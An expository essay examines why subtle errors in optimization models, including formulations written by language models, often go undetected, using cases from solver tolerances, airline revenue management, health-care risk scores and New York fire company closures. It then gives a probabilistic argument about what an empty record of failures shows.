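Computers round their calculations, so solvers cannot require $y$ to be exactly 0 or 1. A common default is to accept any value within 0.00001 of a whole number. A value of 0.00001 therefore counts as zero, and the constraint then allows a flow of $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00001 = 10$ units. If opening the warehouse costs 50,000 dollars, the model counts only 50 cents of that. *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, from the official documentation for the solver Gurobi, works through the same constraint with a flow of 9.999 units and notes that this subverts the constraint's intent.

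The documentation also explains that the solver can reach solutions in this grey zone without searching for them. Solvers usually begin by letting $y$ take fractional values, and because $y$ costs money, the cheapest choice is the smallest value that the constraint permits, which is $x / 1{,}000{,}000$. For any flow up to 10 units, that value is close enough to zero to count as a whole number, so the solver accepts it without setting $y$ to 1, which would incur the full fixed cost, or to 0, which would close the warehouse.

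Whether anyone notices the error depends on the size of $M$. In *Big M and Integrality Tolerance* (2018), a post on an operations research blog, $M$ is ten billion and $y$ is 0.000001, so a closed warehouse ships 10,000 units, which a planner would probably notice. The constraint above allows only 10 units, which could pass for a rounding error in a table of thousands and would not appear in a report that lists only the open warehouses. But in a hypothetical network with 300 possible links, each with that constraint, the solver could send a total of 3,000 units over links that it reports as closed. If no link needs to carry more than 10 units, the plan could avoid almost all the fixed costs that the model was meant to account for.

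This is a known problem, which Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* calls trickle flow and AIMMS's *Integrality Focus* also describes. The Gurobi setting designed to reduce it is off by default. Modellers can also choose a smaller $M$. If the flow can never exceed 1,000 units, reducing $M$ from a million to a thousand cuts the leak from 10 units to 0.01. They can also state the rule directly as "if $y$ is 0, then $x$ is 0", though this may take longer to solve. Setting the tolerance to zero is a common but poor idea, according to *Big M and Integrality Tolerance*, because the solver may then return a worse plan or report that a solvable problem has no solution.

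This partly supports the sceptic, since people found the loophole, explained it publicly and built remedies into their software. But the documentation gives no count of the plans that contained a trickle flow nobody saw, and one user's experience suggests how easily that can happen. In *Binary variables which are not zero*, a question on Gurobi's support site, a user who optimizes energy networks in repeated steps reports a yes/no variable with a value of 0.00000199. The user's program multiplied it by 13,000 to form one constraint in the next step and rounded it to zero to form others. The constraints contradicted one another, so the next step had no solution, and the user went looking for the cause. A single optimization would have produced no such contradiction.

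### Formulations written by language models

Omitting the workshop's repair costs is another kind of error, in which the numbers and arithmetic may be correct but the model describes the wrong problem. Researchers now have many of these errors to study, because people have begun using language models to turn verbal descriptions into optimization models and the programs that solve them.

*SemOPT* (2026) calls a failure syntactic if the program crashes or the solver finds no feasible plan, and semantic if the program runs but returns a value for a problem the user did not pose. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) notes that existing automated repair methods start debugging only when the program raises an error. These methods leave most failures unaddressed, according to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), which puts pure coding errors at 21 to 31 percent of the total.

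The usual test of a generated formulation compares its optimal value with a known answer. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors this test misses. Six operations research experts certified 484 problems, each with a correct formulation and program. Thirteen language models, nine general-purpose and four trained for optimization, then wrote their own formulations and programs. Experts labelled all 6,292 results by hand, checking each formulation against the problem and each program against its formulation.

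Among the results with the right optimal value, the share that still encoded the wrong problem ranged from 1.0 percent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1 percent for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, one of the specialized models. Across all thirteen models, 4,788 results had the right value, and 580 of these, or 12 percent, encoded the wrong problem. The experts found 2,084 faulty results in total, so comparing optimal values missed 28 percent of them. Errors in the objective were rare. The most common faults were in the variables, such as allowing fractions of something that comes only in whole units.

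A faulty formulation can give the right value when the fault doesn't affect the result for the data at hand. Suppose the workshop's supplier delivers at most 35 table tops a week and a language model leaves this limit out. With 120 hours of labour, the best plan is 30 tables either way, and the value of 1,800 dollars is correct. If the owner then hires another worker and has 160 hours, the solver recommends 40 tables and predicts 2,400 dollars. This looks reasonable because labour and output both rise by a third, but the shop can finish only 35 tables, which earn 2,100 dollars and leave 20 hours unused. With the limit included, the plan would have used those hours to make 10 chairs, bringing the total to 2,300 dollars.

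*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) describes a real instance of this masking, one of four found by inspection. A language model had to find the highest-capacity route through a network. It altered some of the links, but the changes did not affect the best route or its capacity of 84, so the answer was still correct.

Until the data change, errors like these are harmless and the solver does not exploit them. It will never exploit some of them, because they forbid good plans instead of permitting bad ones. Managers also did not inspect the resulting plans in the experiments, so the 12 percent measures what a numerical check misses, and a knowledgeable person might miss more or less. But the faults are probably hard to spot by reading. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) examined 100 incorrect formulations from a small language model,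 Qwen2.5-7B, and found that usually only a small part of each was wrong. Another language model judged them, so the measurement is rough.

The error rates depend heavily on the problems and the language models. Li and colleagues left out stronger systems such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because these systems would have made too few errors on the 484 problems to study. They say that such systems can still fail on much harder problems, but that those problems would take experts far more work to certify and label. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 81 percent of the 484 problems completely right. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* reports that on a set of problems that combine several requirements, 91.1 percent of the same model's programs ran and produced a feasible plan, but only 0.5 percent encoded the right problem. The survey takes this second result from the developers of ReLoop, a checking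 method.

ReLoop checks an optimization model for missing constraints without knowing the right answer. It changes a number in the model to an extreme value, solves the problem again and flags the model if the optimal value hardly changes. The test is sensible, but the optimal value of a correct model can also stay nearly the same, for example when the model has spare capacity. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, rebuilt the test and found that it flagged 54.9 percent of correct models.

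ReLoop also passes many faulty outputs. *ORSMT* (2026) examined 18,204 outputs from six language-model generators on 3,034 problems and found 1,905 in which the mathematical formulation and the program did not match. Some of these mismatches made additional decisions feasible, a fault that a solver can exploit. ReLoop judged 1,109 outputs with that fault and passed 1,090 of them.

Li and Hai designed stricter tests that a correct model can never fail. The tests use the role each number plays in the description. For instance, increasing a capacity cannot make the best plan worse, so more labour should never reduce the workshop's maximum profit. Li and Hai planted errors in 326 correct models and tested both versions. The tests raised no false alarms on the correct models and caught 56.1 percent of formulation errors of the main kinds. They caught 40.4 percent of errors that left the optimal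 value unchanged.

In a more realistic trial, a language model had to work out the role of each number and made mistakes. Of the reviewed alarms on formulations with the right optimal value, only 23.2 percent pointed to real structural faults. A further check removed most of the alarms that came from misread descriptions.

Li and Hai also prove that tests of this kind can't detect some errors. They miss a constraint that is absent or faulty if the error doesn't affect the best plan in any test case. Tests that change one number at a time can't detect a unit error in one coefficient, although swapping all the data for two equivalent items, such as two farms, can reveal it. The tests also can't detect errors in the description itself. If the description gives food A 0.25 pounds of dry matter per 100 calories, a program that uses 0.25 will pass even if the true figure is different.

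## Why errors in use go unnoticed or unrecorded

When a faulty plan passes inspection, its results are the next chance to catch it. But to measure the harm, an organization would need to know what would have happened under a better plan.

Most firms compare a new planning system with whatever they did before. Suppose a delivery company spends 10 million dollars a year on its routes. A correct model would cut that to 8.8 million, but the company's model contains an exploited error and cuts it only to 9.1 million. The accounts show a saving of 900,000 dollars, and the company is satisfied. It has no record of the further 300,000 dollars a year it could have saved, because it never drove the better routes.

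DeJans (2026), in *Getting to the Obvious Answer the Hard Way*, describes a cost that stayed hidden in much this way. A large manufacturer had negotiated a minimum purchase volume three years earlier, and its planners still treated it as fixed although demand had changed. DeJans's team let the solver break such rules for a penalty, so that planners could see what each rule cost. This one cost hundreds of thousands of dollars every planning cycle. "I had no idea that constraint was costing us that much," said a procurement manager, who removed it that afternoon. An outdated constraint differs from an exploited error because it forbids good plans instead of making bad ones attractive. DeJans does not name the firm, so outsiders cannot check his figures. Still, it is a believable case of a large, recurring cost that nobody had found in the accounts.

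Ordinary variation can hide small losses even from a firm that looks for them. Suppose a chain of shops earns about 100,000 dollars a week, with a standard deviation of 10,000 due to factors such as weather and holidays. A subtle error in its new stock model costs the chain 2,000 dollars a week. If the chain compares its average over $n$ weeks before the change with its average over $n$ weeks after, the standard error of the difference is $10{,}000\sqrt{2/n}$. The loss reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, only when $n$ is 200. The chain therefore needs nearly four years of results both before and after the change, with nothing else changing. Even then, the measured loss would fall short of the threshold about half the time.

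### Decisions that shape their own evidence

Some decisions also change the data that people would use to check them. In the standard example, an airline sells discounted seats on a flight until the number of seats left falls to a limit called the protection level. It holds back the remaining seats because passengers who pay full fare often book late.

A formula called Littlewood's rule sets the protection level. Suppose the discount fare is 70 percent of the full fare. Selling a seat at a discount brings in 0.7 of a full fare for certain, while holding it brings in a full fare only if somebody turns up to pay it. The airline should therefore hold the seat if the chance of that is above 70 percent. If $D$ is the number of full-fare customers, $f_1$ the full fare and $f_2$ the discount fare, the airline protects the largest number of seats $L$ for which

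$$f_1 \, P(D \ge L) \ge f_2 .$$

The rule treats $D$ as a fact about the market. But some travellers who would pay full fare will buy a discount ticket if one is on sale, so the number of full-fare customers depends on how many discount tickets the airline offers. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) showed what can happen when an airline ignores this and keeps updating its forecast from past sales. A full article on the effect followed under the same title (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006).

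A hypothetical flight with no randomness shows how the spiral works. It has 100 seats, a full fare of 300 dollars and a discount fare of 210. Twenty travellers need a ticket they can change, so they always pay full fare. Another 80 book earlier and prefer a discount, but would pay full fare. Before the airline introduced discounts, it sold all 100 seats at full fare and earned 30,000 dollars. It now forecasts full-fare demand from full-fare sales on the previous flight. Suppose that, to allow for uncertainty, it reserves nine seats for every ten full-fare customers it expects.

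| Flight | Forecast of full-fare demand | Seats protected | Full-fare tickets sold | Discount tickets sold | Revenue (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 29,100 |
| 2 | 90 | 81 | 81 | 19 | 28,290 |
| 3 | 81 | 73 | 73 | 27 | 27,570 |
| 4 | 73 | 66 | 66 | 34 | 26,940 |
| 17 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 80 | 22,800 |

On the first flight, ten travellers who would have paid full fare buy the ten discount tickets. The airline records 90 full-fare sales, concludes that demand is weaker than it thought, and offers 19 discounts on the next flight. By the seventeenth flight, every flexible traveller pays the lower fare and revenue has fallen by 24 percent. The forecast was too high by 10 tickets on the first flight and by 7 on the fourth, but it is exactly right on the last, so an analyst who judged the model by its forecasts would be satisfied with it.

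The exploited error is that the model ignores how discounts affect full-fare sales, so each discount seems to cost the airline less than it does. An airline that treats past sales as a measure of demand cannot detect this error from them. It would have to try something different, such as withholding discounts on some randomly chosen flights.

Kleywegt and colleagues use a more realistic example in which customers arrive at random. On average, 50 customers who want only a discount ticket arrive first, followed by 50 who are flexible and 50 who want only a full-fare ticket. The airline wrongly assumes that there are 75 of the first kind and 75 of the last. Its model recommends a protection level of 70 seats out of 100, but the best level is 95. If the airline starts at 100 and updates the level after each flight, the level falls to the worst possible value. The airline would have done better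 to keep its original wrong forecast. In this example, the airline counts only tickets sold, so it also misses full-fare customers who find the plane full, which lowers its estimates further.

These results come from a simplified model and do not measure any airline's losses. According to the 2004 paper, some practitioners already knew about the effect, and other researchers had simulated it in 2001. So people in the industry did eventually notice it, but this does not show how many flights that took or how many airlines never noticed.

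### Harm that the usual measure leaves out

A decision can also look successful because the organization measures the wrong outcome. A well-documented example from American health care shows how an error can survive years of routine checking. The example involves a prediction tool rather than a solver, so nothing in it searched for errors to exploit.

Health systems run programmes that give some patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their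 risk score from the software was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, and the hospital used the prediction as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. The cost predictions were good for both Black and White patients. Among the 5 percent with the highest scores, average costs that year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Anyone who compared the scores with later spending would have found little wrong.

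Obermeyer and colleagues also compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. The researchers point to distrust of the health system, the way doctors treat Black patients, and barriers such as transport. Software that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

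To estimate the effect on places in the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Better software would probably achieve a smaller increase, because the simulation used health information that nobody has in advance. When the researchers trained their own prediction tools, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group if the tool predicted costs, and nearly twice that share, 26.7 percent, if it predicted chronic conditions.

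Human review corrected little of the problem. Doctors saw information from each patient's records before deciding whom to enrol, and 19.2 percent of the patients who joined the programme were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if patients with similar scores had been enrolled at random. Professional evaluation overlooked the same problem because the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used products of this type, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

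The researchers found the bias because they had access to the software's inputs, predictions and objective, and to the patients' later health, a combination that outsiders rarely get. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the software to predict a mixture of health and cost cut that excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. The repair was straightforward once somebody had measured the right thing, but by then health systems were already using the software on millions of patients.

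### Who writes up a project

Even when somebody notices an error, it may never be publicly recorded. Most accounts of optimization projects come from the people who carried them out, and those people have more reason to write when a project goes well. DeJans belonged to the team he describes, credits its work with nearly 400 million dollars in extra profit, and now works for the solver company Gurobi. An analyst whose model had lost that much would have found it much harder to publish an account of it, though none of this makes DeJans's account wrong.

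The best-known collection of success stories comes from the Franz Edelman Award, a competition that began in 1972. INFORMS, the main international association for operations research, now runs it. *Introduction* (Lustig, Pekgün and Chari, 2026) describes the 2025 competition. Finalists must have put their work into practice, with significant, verifiable and measurable impact. A committee chooses semifinalists, and verifiers check their claims with the project team, the people who use the system and the client's managers. The committee then selects six finalists. Coaches help them improve their papers and presentations, and a panel of judges picks the winner.

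Verification makes these claims more trustworthy than those in an ordinary company announcement. In INFORMS's *Inside the Edelman Competition* (2005), the British verifiers John Ranyard and Robert Fildes describe checking an entry in 2003 that had clear benefits but seemed weaker than earlier finalists. They declined to recommend it strongly, and it did not reach the final. The committee also classes some entries as "green apples", meaning it is too early to validate their savings fully.

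According to the same account, there is some partisanship when the committee chooses finalists, and an entry's verifier normally becomes its coach. In 2004 Ranyard and Fildes verified an entry from Philips, the electronics company, whose executives supported a claim of more than 50 million euros in savings. The two verifiers strongly recommended the entry and then agreed to coach the team, and Ranyard spent eight hours rehearsing with the team the day before the conference. All 18 coaches in 2025 are also on the list of committee members and verifiers, although none served as a judge.

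A more basic limitation is that the verifiers check whether the claimed improvement is real, but the procedure does not require anyone to show that a better plan was impossible or to look for harm that the client does not measure. The delivery company with the faulty routes would pass, because it did save $900,000. Verification can also come early in a system's life. The waste company WM, a finalist in April 2025, reported savings from 2024. Other projects are older, such as the one that the Chinese delivery firm SF Express began in 2018.

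The finalists for the Franz Edelman Award cannot show how often optimization goes wrong, because the prize is for excellence and reasonably leaves out failures. INFORMS is open about this purpose, and its page on the award offers videos of past competitions for "teaching, marketing, or publicizing OR/MS practice successes". *Franz Edelman Award for Management Science Achievement* (Finkelberg, Graves and Rothkopf, 1996) counts more than 40 entries in the 24th annual competition, and each came from someone who thought they had a success to report.

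When practitioners discuss failure, they often mean that nobody used the model. According to DeJans, the well-known practitioner Gene Woolsey and his followers held that projects fail more often because analysts misunderstand people than because the mathematics is bad. DeJans's own version is that optimization fails when it gives correct answers that an organization is not ready to act on. By that standard, a firm succeeds if it trusts its model and carries out the plan, even if the plan contains a subtle error.

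Unused models also inflate the sceptic's record of models that caused no disaster. In their largely positive review, *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, Green and Kolesar (2004) acknowledge that organizations put published models into practice less often than one might hope. A model that never guided a decision could not have caused a disaster, so the absence of one is not evidence that the model is safe.

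### The New York fire companies

The same project sometimes appears as a success in one literature and as a disaster in another. In 1968 the New York City Fire Department and the New York City-Rand Institute, an offshoot of the RAND Corporation, began a joint project to cope with a steep rise in demand for the department's services. The department had 375 fire companies, each a crew and its vehicle. In November 1972 it disbanded six and moved seven others. In areas with many fires, it also began to send fewer companies to alarms less likely to be serious.

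*Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the project team's own paper, reports savings of more than $5 million a year, a lighter workload for the companies and a fairer distribution of companies across the city. The project was a finalist in the 1974 competition for what is now the Edelman Award.

The team judged a plan mainly by response time, which is how long fire companies take to reach a fire. Thomson (2012), in a critical article for the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*, quotes the team's reasoning from 1975. The team presumed that a policy with shorter response times would also save lives and property, although they did not know by how much. They looked for areas that could lose a company and still have response times as good as those in other areas with the same hazard level.

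The researchers Deborah and Rodrick Wallace have criticized this work since they began studying the closures in the 1970s. In a summary that Thomson quotes, they object that the team relied on calculated travel times instead of data on deaths, injuries, damage and how busy each company was, and that it validated its models only against another model, a simulation. They also argue that the resulting cuts badly weakened the fire service and appear to have set off an epidemic of fires that spread from one neighbourhood to the next. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, published by Verso Books, which also published the Wallaces' book on the subject, largely blames RAND's recommendations for the fires that destroyed much of the South Bronx.

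If the critics are right, this was a subtle exploited error. Thomson suggests how it could have arisen. The city had opened many fire companies where fires were common, so response times in those areas were short. Looking for short response times would therefore reveal apparent spare capacity in the areas with the most fires. Closing one company appears to matter little when others are close by, but in a busy area the others may already be out at another fire.

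Thomson tested part of this idea with data on more than 21,000 serious fires between 2002 and 2010. Of 26 closures that the city made in 2003 or proposed in 2011, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. But these closures came decades after the RAND project, and their locations do not show how much damage the closures caused. The RAND team also compared areas with the same level of hazard, so it did not simply ignore the risk of fire.

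Members of the team have defended their work. Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues (1980), in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, complained that the Wallaces were using an unrelated paper as an excuse to repeat allegations they had made for more than three years. Kolesar (2012), in *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, looked back on the project to identify why it had such a high impact. When the journalist Joe Flood blamed the model in his book *The Fires* (2010), Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe accused him of misleading facts and flawed analysis in a detailed rebuttal.

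Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Kolesar worked on the project and the Wallaces had campaigned against the closures. Demand for the fire service was already soaring before the first closures, so a later increase in fires does not by itself show that the closures caused it. The project team wrote about six disbanded companies, whereas the Wallaces criticized 35 cuts between 1972 and 1975, along with smaller crews. Responsibility for the later cuts is a separate question from the quality of the model. *The Fires Next Time*, a review of Flood's book in New Politics, describes his explanation as a combination of tight finances, a reforming mayor, a fire commissioner who believed in rational management and a model that reassured them all.

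It is therefore unclear whether the model did serious harm. Someone who searched the operations research journals for disasters would mostly find this project listed among the field's achievements, although *Management Science* did publish the Wallaces' criticism with the team's reply. Someone who read only the critics would conclude that optimization had helped to burn down the Bronx. Decades later, the two groups still disagree about whether the model did enormous harm, even though the city kept records of its fires. A harm of a few percent in a private firm would be much less likely to start an argument.

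### Why the surviving stories are so strange

Retelling also distorts the record, because people repeat the errors that make good stories. Segregation by Design's *The Bronx*, a popular account of the fires, says that RAND ignored the river between Harlem and the South Bronx when it estimated travel times. This claim may or may not be accurate, but it is easy to remember because anyone can see why a river would affect a fire engine's route. The Wallaces' summary of their main criticisms does not mention it. Their first objection, that calculated travel time is the wrong basis for designing a fire service, is potentially more damaging but makes a less interesting story.

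People probably still remember the vinegar in Dantzig's first computed menu because the error was obvious. If the menu also contained slightly too much of some vegetable, nobody would have remembered that.

Suppose analysts discover 100 exploited errors, 20 absurd and 80 dull, and tell other people about half of the absurd ones but only one in twenty of the dull ones. Ten absurd stories and four dull ones then circulate, so 71 percent of the stories are absurd, compared with 20 percent of the discovered errors. Counting undiscovered errors would probably widen this gap, because they tend to look ordinary.

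A sceptic who has mostly heard stories about vinegar and bouillon cubes may expect exploited errors to be easy to recognize. Someone who worries about AI may draw on the same stories and expect its failures to be more bizarre than most would be. Neither can use anecdotes to estimate how common the dull errors are.

### Losses that are hard to hide

The sceptic can reply that serious losses eventually come to light, because they show up in the accounts, customers complain, and competitors with better models take business away. This is a strong argument when the losses are large. In the shops example, an error that costs 2,000 dollars a week takes 200 weeks to reach the threshold of two standard errors, while one that costs 10,000 dollars a week takes only 8. The time needed is inversely proportional to the square of the loss, so an organization that keeps any sort of accounts should soon notice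 a very large, steady loss.

In the same calculation, the larger error has cost the chain 80,000 dollars by the time its loss reaches the threshold, while the smaller one has cost 400,000. The smaller error does more total damage because it goes on for much longer before it shows clearly in the accounts.

Noticing a loss is also easier than finding its cause. The airline in the spiral can see that its revenue has fallen by 24 percent. But its managers may infer from the sales figures that fewer people want full-fare tickets, blame the economy or a rival, and leave the model alone. Competition helps only if some competitor avoids the error. If all the airlines on a route use the same forecasting method, each will see the others' revenue fall too, and the decline will look like a change in the market. The makers of health software were in a similar position. The cost-based approach was common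 across the industry, so a hospital could not easily have found the problem by switching to another product.

Firms can also survive for a long time without the profit that a better plan would bring. DeJans's manufacturer was one of the largest in the world, and by his account it had been forgoing more than 40,000 finished units a year under its old planning process, without competitors forcing it to find them. The cause was manual planning rather than an exploited error, but a firm that can survive one kind of loss could presumably survive the other.

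An organization's financial accounts are least helpful for revealing errors when those errors harm someone else. The hospital did not lose money when its software passed over sick patients who generated little spending, and those patients could not know their scores. A fire department can record its savings in the year it closes a fire company, while residents pay for any additional damage.

The sceptic's reply works best for decisions organizations make repeatedly. A chain that sets its stock levels every week will eventually have 200 weeks of results, and it can change its model as soon as it suspects an error. A city that closes a fire company, or a manufacturer that decides where to build a plant, has only one outcome to examine, and by then it may be too late to reverse the decision.

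## How much the missing cases weaken the inference

Write $d$ for the recording rate of harmful errors that are already in use. It is the product of $a$, the chance that anyone notices such an error, and $b$, the chance that an error, once noticed, reaches the record:

$$d = a \times b .$$

If people notice one harmful subtle error in ten and write up one in ten of those, $d$ is 0.01, and 99 out of 100 such errors are missing from the record. A low rate of either noticing or reporting is enough to make $d$ small. A firm might find every error in its plans, but if it publishes none of them, outsiders won't learn about any. $d$ also depends on the kind of error, and might be 0.9 for an error that destroys a factory and 0.001 for one that adds 1 percent to a fuel bill.

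### An upper limit on the error rate

Doctors face a similar problem when a new treatment has not yet harmed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. They recommend using $3/n$ as the upper 95 percent limit on the probability of a complication that has not occurred in $n$ operations, when $n$ is more than 30.

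The 3 comes from the chance of seeing no complications. If each operation has a probability $p$ of the complication, the chance of $n$ operations without one is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. This falls to 5 percent when $np$ is about 3. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, give the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors. None of the first 100 has had a cardiac arrest. The upper limit on the risk is 3 percent, because at that risk a group of 100 patients would still have no arrests about one time in twenty.

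The rule assumes that the hospital would know if a patient's heart stopped. An optimization project may contain a harmful subtle error without anybody knowing, so what has to be rare is an error that also reaches the record, which has probability $pd$. Putting $pd$ in place of $p$ gives

$$p \le \frac{3}{nd} .$$

Suppose 1,000 projects have no recorded harmful subtle error. The upper limit on the true rate is 0.3 percent of projects if $d$ is 1, 3 percent if $d$ is 0.1, and 30 percent if $d$ is 0.01. If $d$ is below about 0.003, the formula gives more than 100 percent, so the lack of recorded errors would not rule out a harmful subtle error in every project.

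An upper limit of 30 percent means that the record does little to rule out such an error in 30 percent of projects, not that this rate is likely. For a single best estimate when no events have been observed, Quigley and his co-authors propose $2/(5n)$. For 1,000 projects, that is 0.04 percent if $d$ is 1, and dividing by $d$ as before gives 4 percent if $d$ is 0.01. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen out of caution can backfire when people use them in later calculations. It recommends starting from all the available information, including what people knew before they saw the data, and reporting the full range of uncertainty.

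The sceptic can point out that operations researchers have completed far more than 1,000 projects. The limit depends only on the product $nd$, so a large number of projects can make up for a low recording rate. With 100,000 projects and a $d$ of 0.01, the limit is back to 0.3 percent. Projects count towards $n$ only if somebody used the model to make decisions, but there must still be many of them. This would be a strong defence if the projects were independent.

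### Few errors or many

A direct comparison of two hypotheses shows the effect of $d$ more clearly. Suppose the true rate of harmful subtle errors is either 1 or 50 per 1,000 projects. Over 1,000 projects, the average number of recorded errors would be $d$ at the low rate and $50d$ at the high rate. The number in any particular set of 1,000 varies by chance, roughly following a Poisson distribution, so the probability of no recorded errors at all is about $e^{-d}$ at the low rate and $e^{-50d}$ at the high rate. Silence therefore favours the low rate by a factor of

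$$\frac{e^{-d}}{e^{-50d}} = e^{49d} .$$

The last column of the table gives the probability that the low rate is correct, for someone who thought the two rates equally likely before seeing the record.

| Recording rate $d$ | Recorded errors expected at the high rate | Upper 95% limit on the true rate | Factor by which silence favours the low rate | Probability of the low rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
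| 0.5 | 25 | 0.6% | 44 billion | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 3% | 134 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 30% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | none | 1.05 | 51% |

A fairly low recording rate weakens the inference only slightly. Even if nine errors in ten go unrecorded, 50 errors would leave about five traces, so finding none would be surprising. The evidence loses most of its force as the recording rate falls from 10% to 1%, because the expected number of traces drops below one. With 1,000 projects, the objection therefore works only if nearly all errors go unrecorded.

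Assuming that the record contains no harmful subtle errors is also a simplification. If it contains a few, each represents $1/d$ errors on average, where $d$ is the probability that such an error is recorded. Three recorded cases suggest about 30 errors if $d$ is 0.1 and about 300 if it is 0.01.

### Shared errors and shared blind spots

These calculations assume that the projects are independent, meaning that an error in one project doesn't make an error in another more likely, and that missing one error doesn't make people more likely to miss the rest. Some errors can be easier to notice than others. If $d$ varies by chance from one error to the next, the formulas can use its average.

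Projects often share errors because analysts reuse models. Suppose 1,000 projects use 50 templates, with 20 projects to a template, and an error in a template affects all 20. If each project has a 10 percent chance of bringing the error into the record, a faulty template's recording rate is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 0.88. But the sample is only 50 templates, so the upper limit on the share of faulty ones is $3/(50 \times 0.88)$, or about 7 percent, compared with 3 percent for 1,000 independent projects.

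A shared blind spot weakens the inference much more. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that no organization measures the harm from a certain kind of error, so that $d$ is 0 everywhere, and a 10 percent chance that they do measure it and $d$ is 0.5. The average $d$ is 0.05. If each error independently had that chance of reaching the record, the absence of reports from 1,000 projects would favour the low rate by a factor of about 12. With the shared blind spot, the factor is only 1.07, because the most likely reason for the absence of reports under either rate is that nobody measures the harm. A hundred times as many projects would not help, because they would all have the same blind spot.

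Everyone who evaluated the health software that passed over sick Black patients looked at its cost predictions, so they shared a blind spot. Their approval did not count as several independent checks. The long history of operations research is therefore reassuring only to the extent that people have examined it in different ways.

### Eddington's net

The extreme case, in which $d$ is 0 for some kinds of error, resembles a parable that the astronomer Arthur Eddington told in his 1938 lectures on the philosophy of science (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Ichthyologist Quotes*). A fish scientist casts a net and concludes from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that the sea has plenty of smaller creatures that the net can't catch. The scientist replies that anything his net can't catch lies outside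 the study of fish.

Broad explains in *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science* that anyone who had noticed the size of the mesh could have worked out the first conclusion without going fishing. That conclusion should have read "No fish that I can catch" will ever be smaller than a certain length. Eddington wanted the parable to support a much bolder claim, that physicists could deduce all the fundamental laws of physics from the way people observe and think, but the point about the net doesn't depend on that claim.

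A plausibility check works like the mesh. If managers stop only the plans that look wrong, anyone who knows this can predict, without seeing any rejected plans, that they will look wrong.

The conclusion about gills has a better basis because the mesh sorts creatures by size, not anatomy. It could still be false if small creatures are less likely to have gills, but the net does not guarantee a catch that supports it. The record of optimization is also better evidence on some questions than on others. It is good evidence that solvers exploit errors in their models, since one well-documented case is enough to establish that, and a selection effect could not have created that case.

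The philosopher Elliott Sober analysed the parable by comparing how probable the catch would be under different hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis is that all the fish in a lake are long, and another is that only half are. If the net cannot hold short fish, every fish caught will be long under both hypotheses. The catch is equally probable under both, so it cannot favour either one, however many fish it contains.

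If a net keeps every long fish but only one short fish in a hundred, and half the fish in the lake are short, then about 1 percent of the catch will be short. A catch of 100 fish with no short ones favours the hypothesis that all the fish in the lake are long over the hypothesis that half are short by a factor of 2.7, and a catch of 1,000 with no short ones favours it by a factor of about 21,000. More data can therefore make up for the missing cases when a few of them still reach the record, but when none do, only a different way of collecting data will help.

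### What silence is evidence of

People who make this objection often use the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the wording to an argument among geologists in the 1890s, one of whom credited it to Dugald Bell. Yet Bell argued from missing evidence in 1897. He argued that the sea had never covered the land in question, because such a flood would have left traces all over the country and geologists had found very few.

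Sober's view, as Brewer reports it, explains why Bell could reasonably do this. Missing evidence counts strongly against a hypothesis when that hypothesis made the evidence very likely, and only weakly when it didn't. The slogan is therefore false, but it is close to the truth whenever people had little chance of finding anything. Similarly, the factor $e^{49d}$ is more than 1 whenever $d$ is above zero, but it can be so close to 1 that it makes no practical difference.

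*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives an example in which the absence of evidence is uninformative. A man in a snowbound cabin sees no bear tracks outside, which would normally suggest that no bear has visited. But he is staying with a friend who always covers up bear tracks, so he would see clean snow whether or not a bear had come. Similarly, if an analyst quietly corrects a model's errors, outsiders will see none whether or not the model had any.

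Stephens also requires that somebody has looked for the missing evidence. If nobody has checked whether a drug has harmful side effects, the lack of reports is no evidence that it is safe. Many optimization projects are in this position. The delivery company, for example, compared its new routes only with its old ones.

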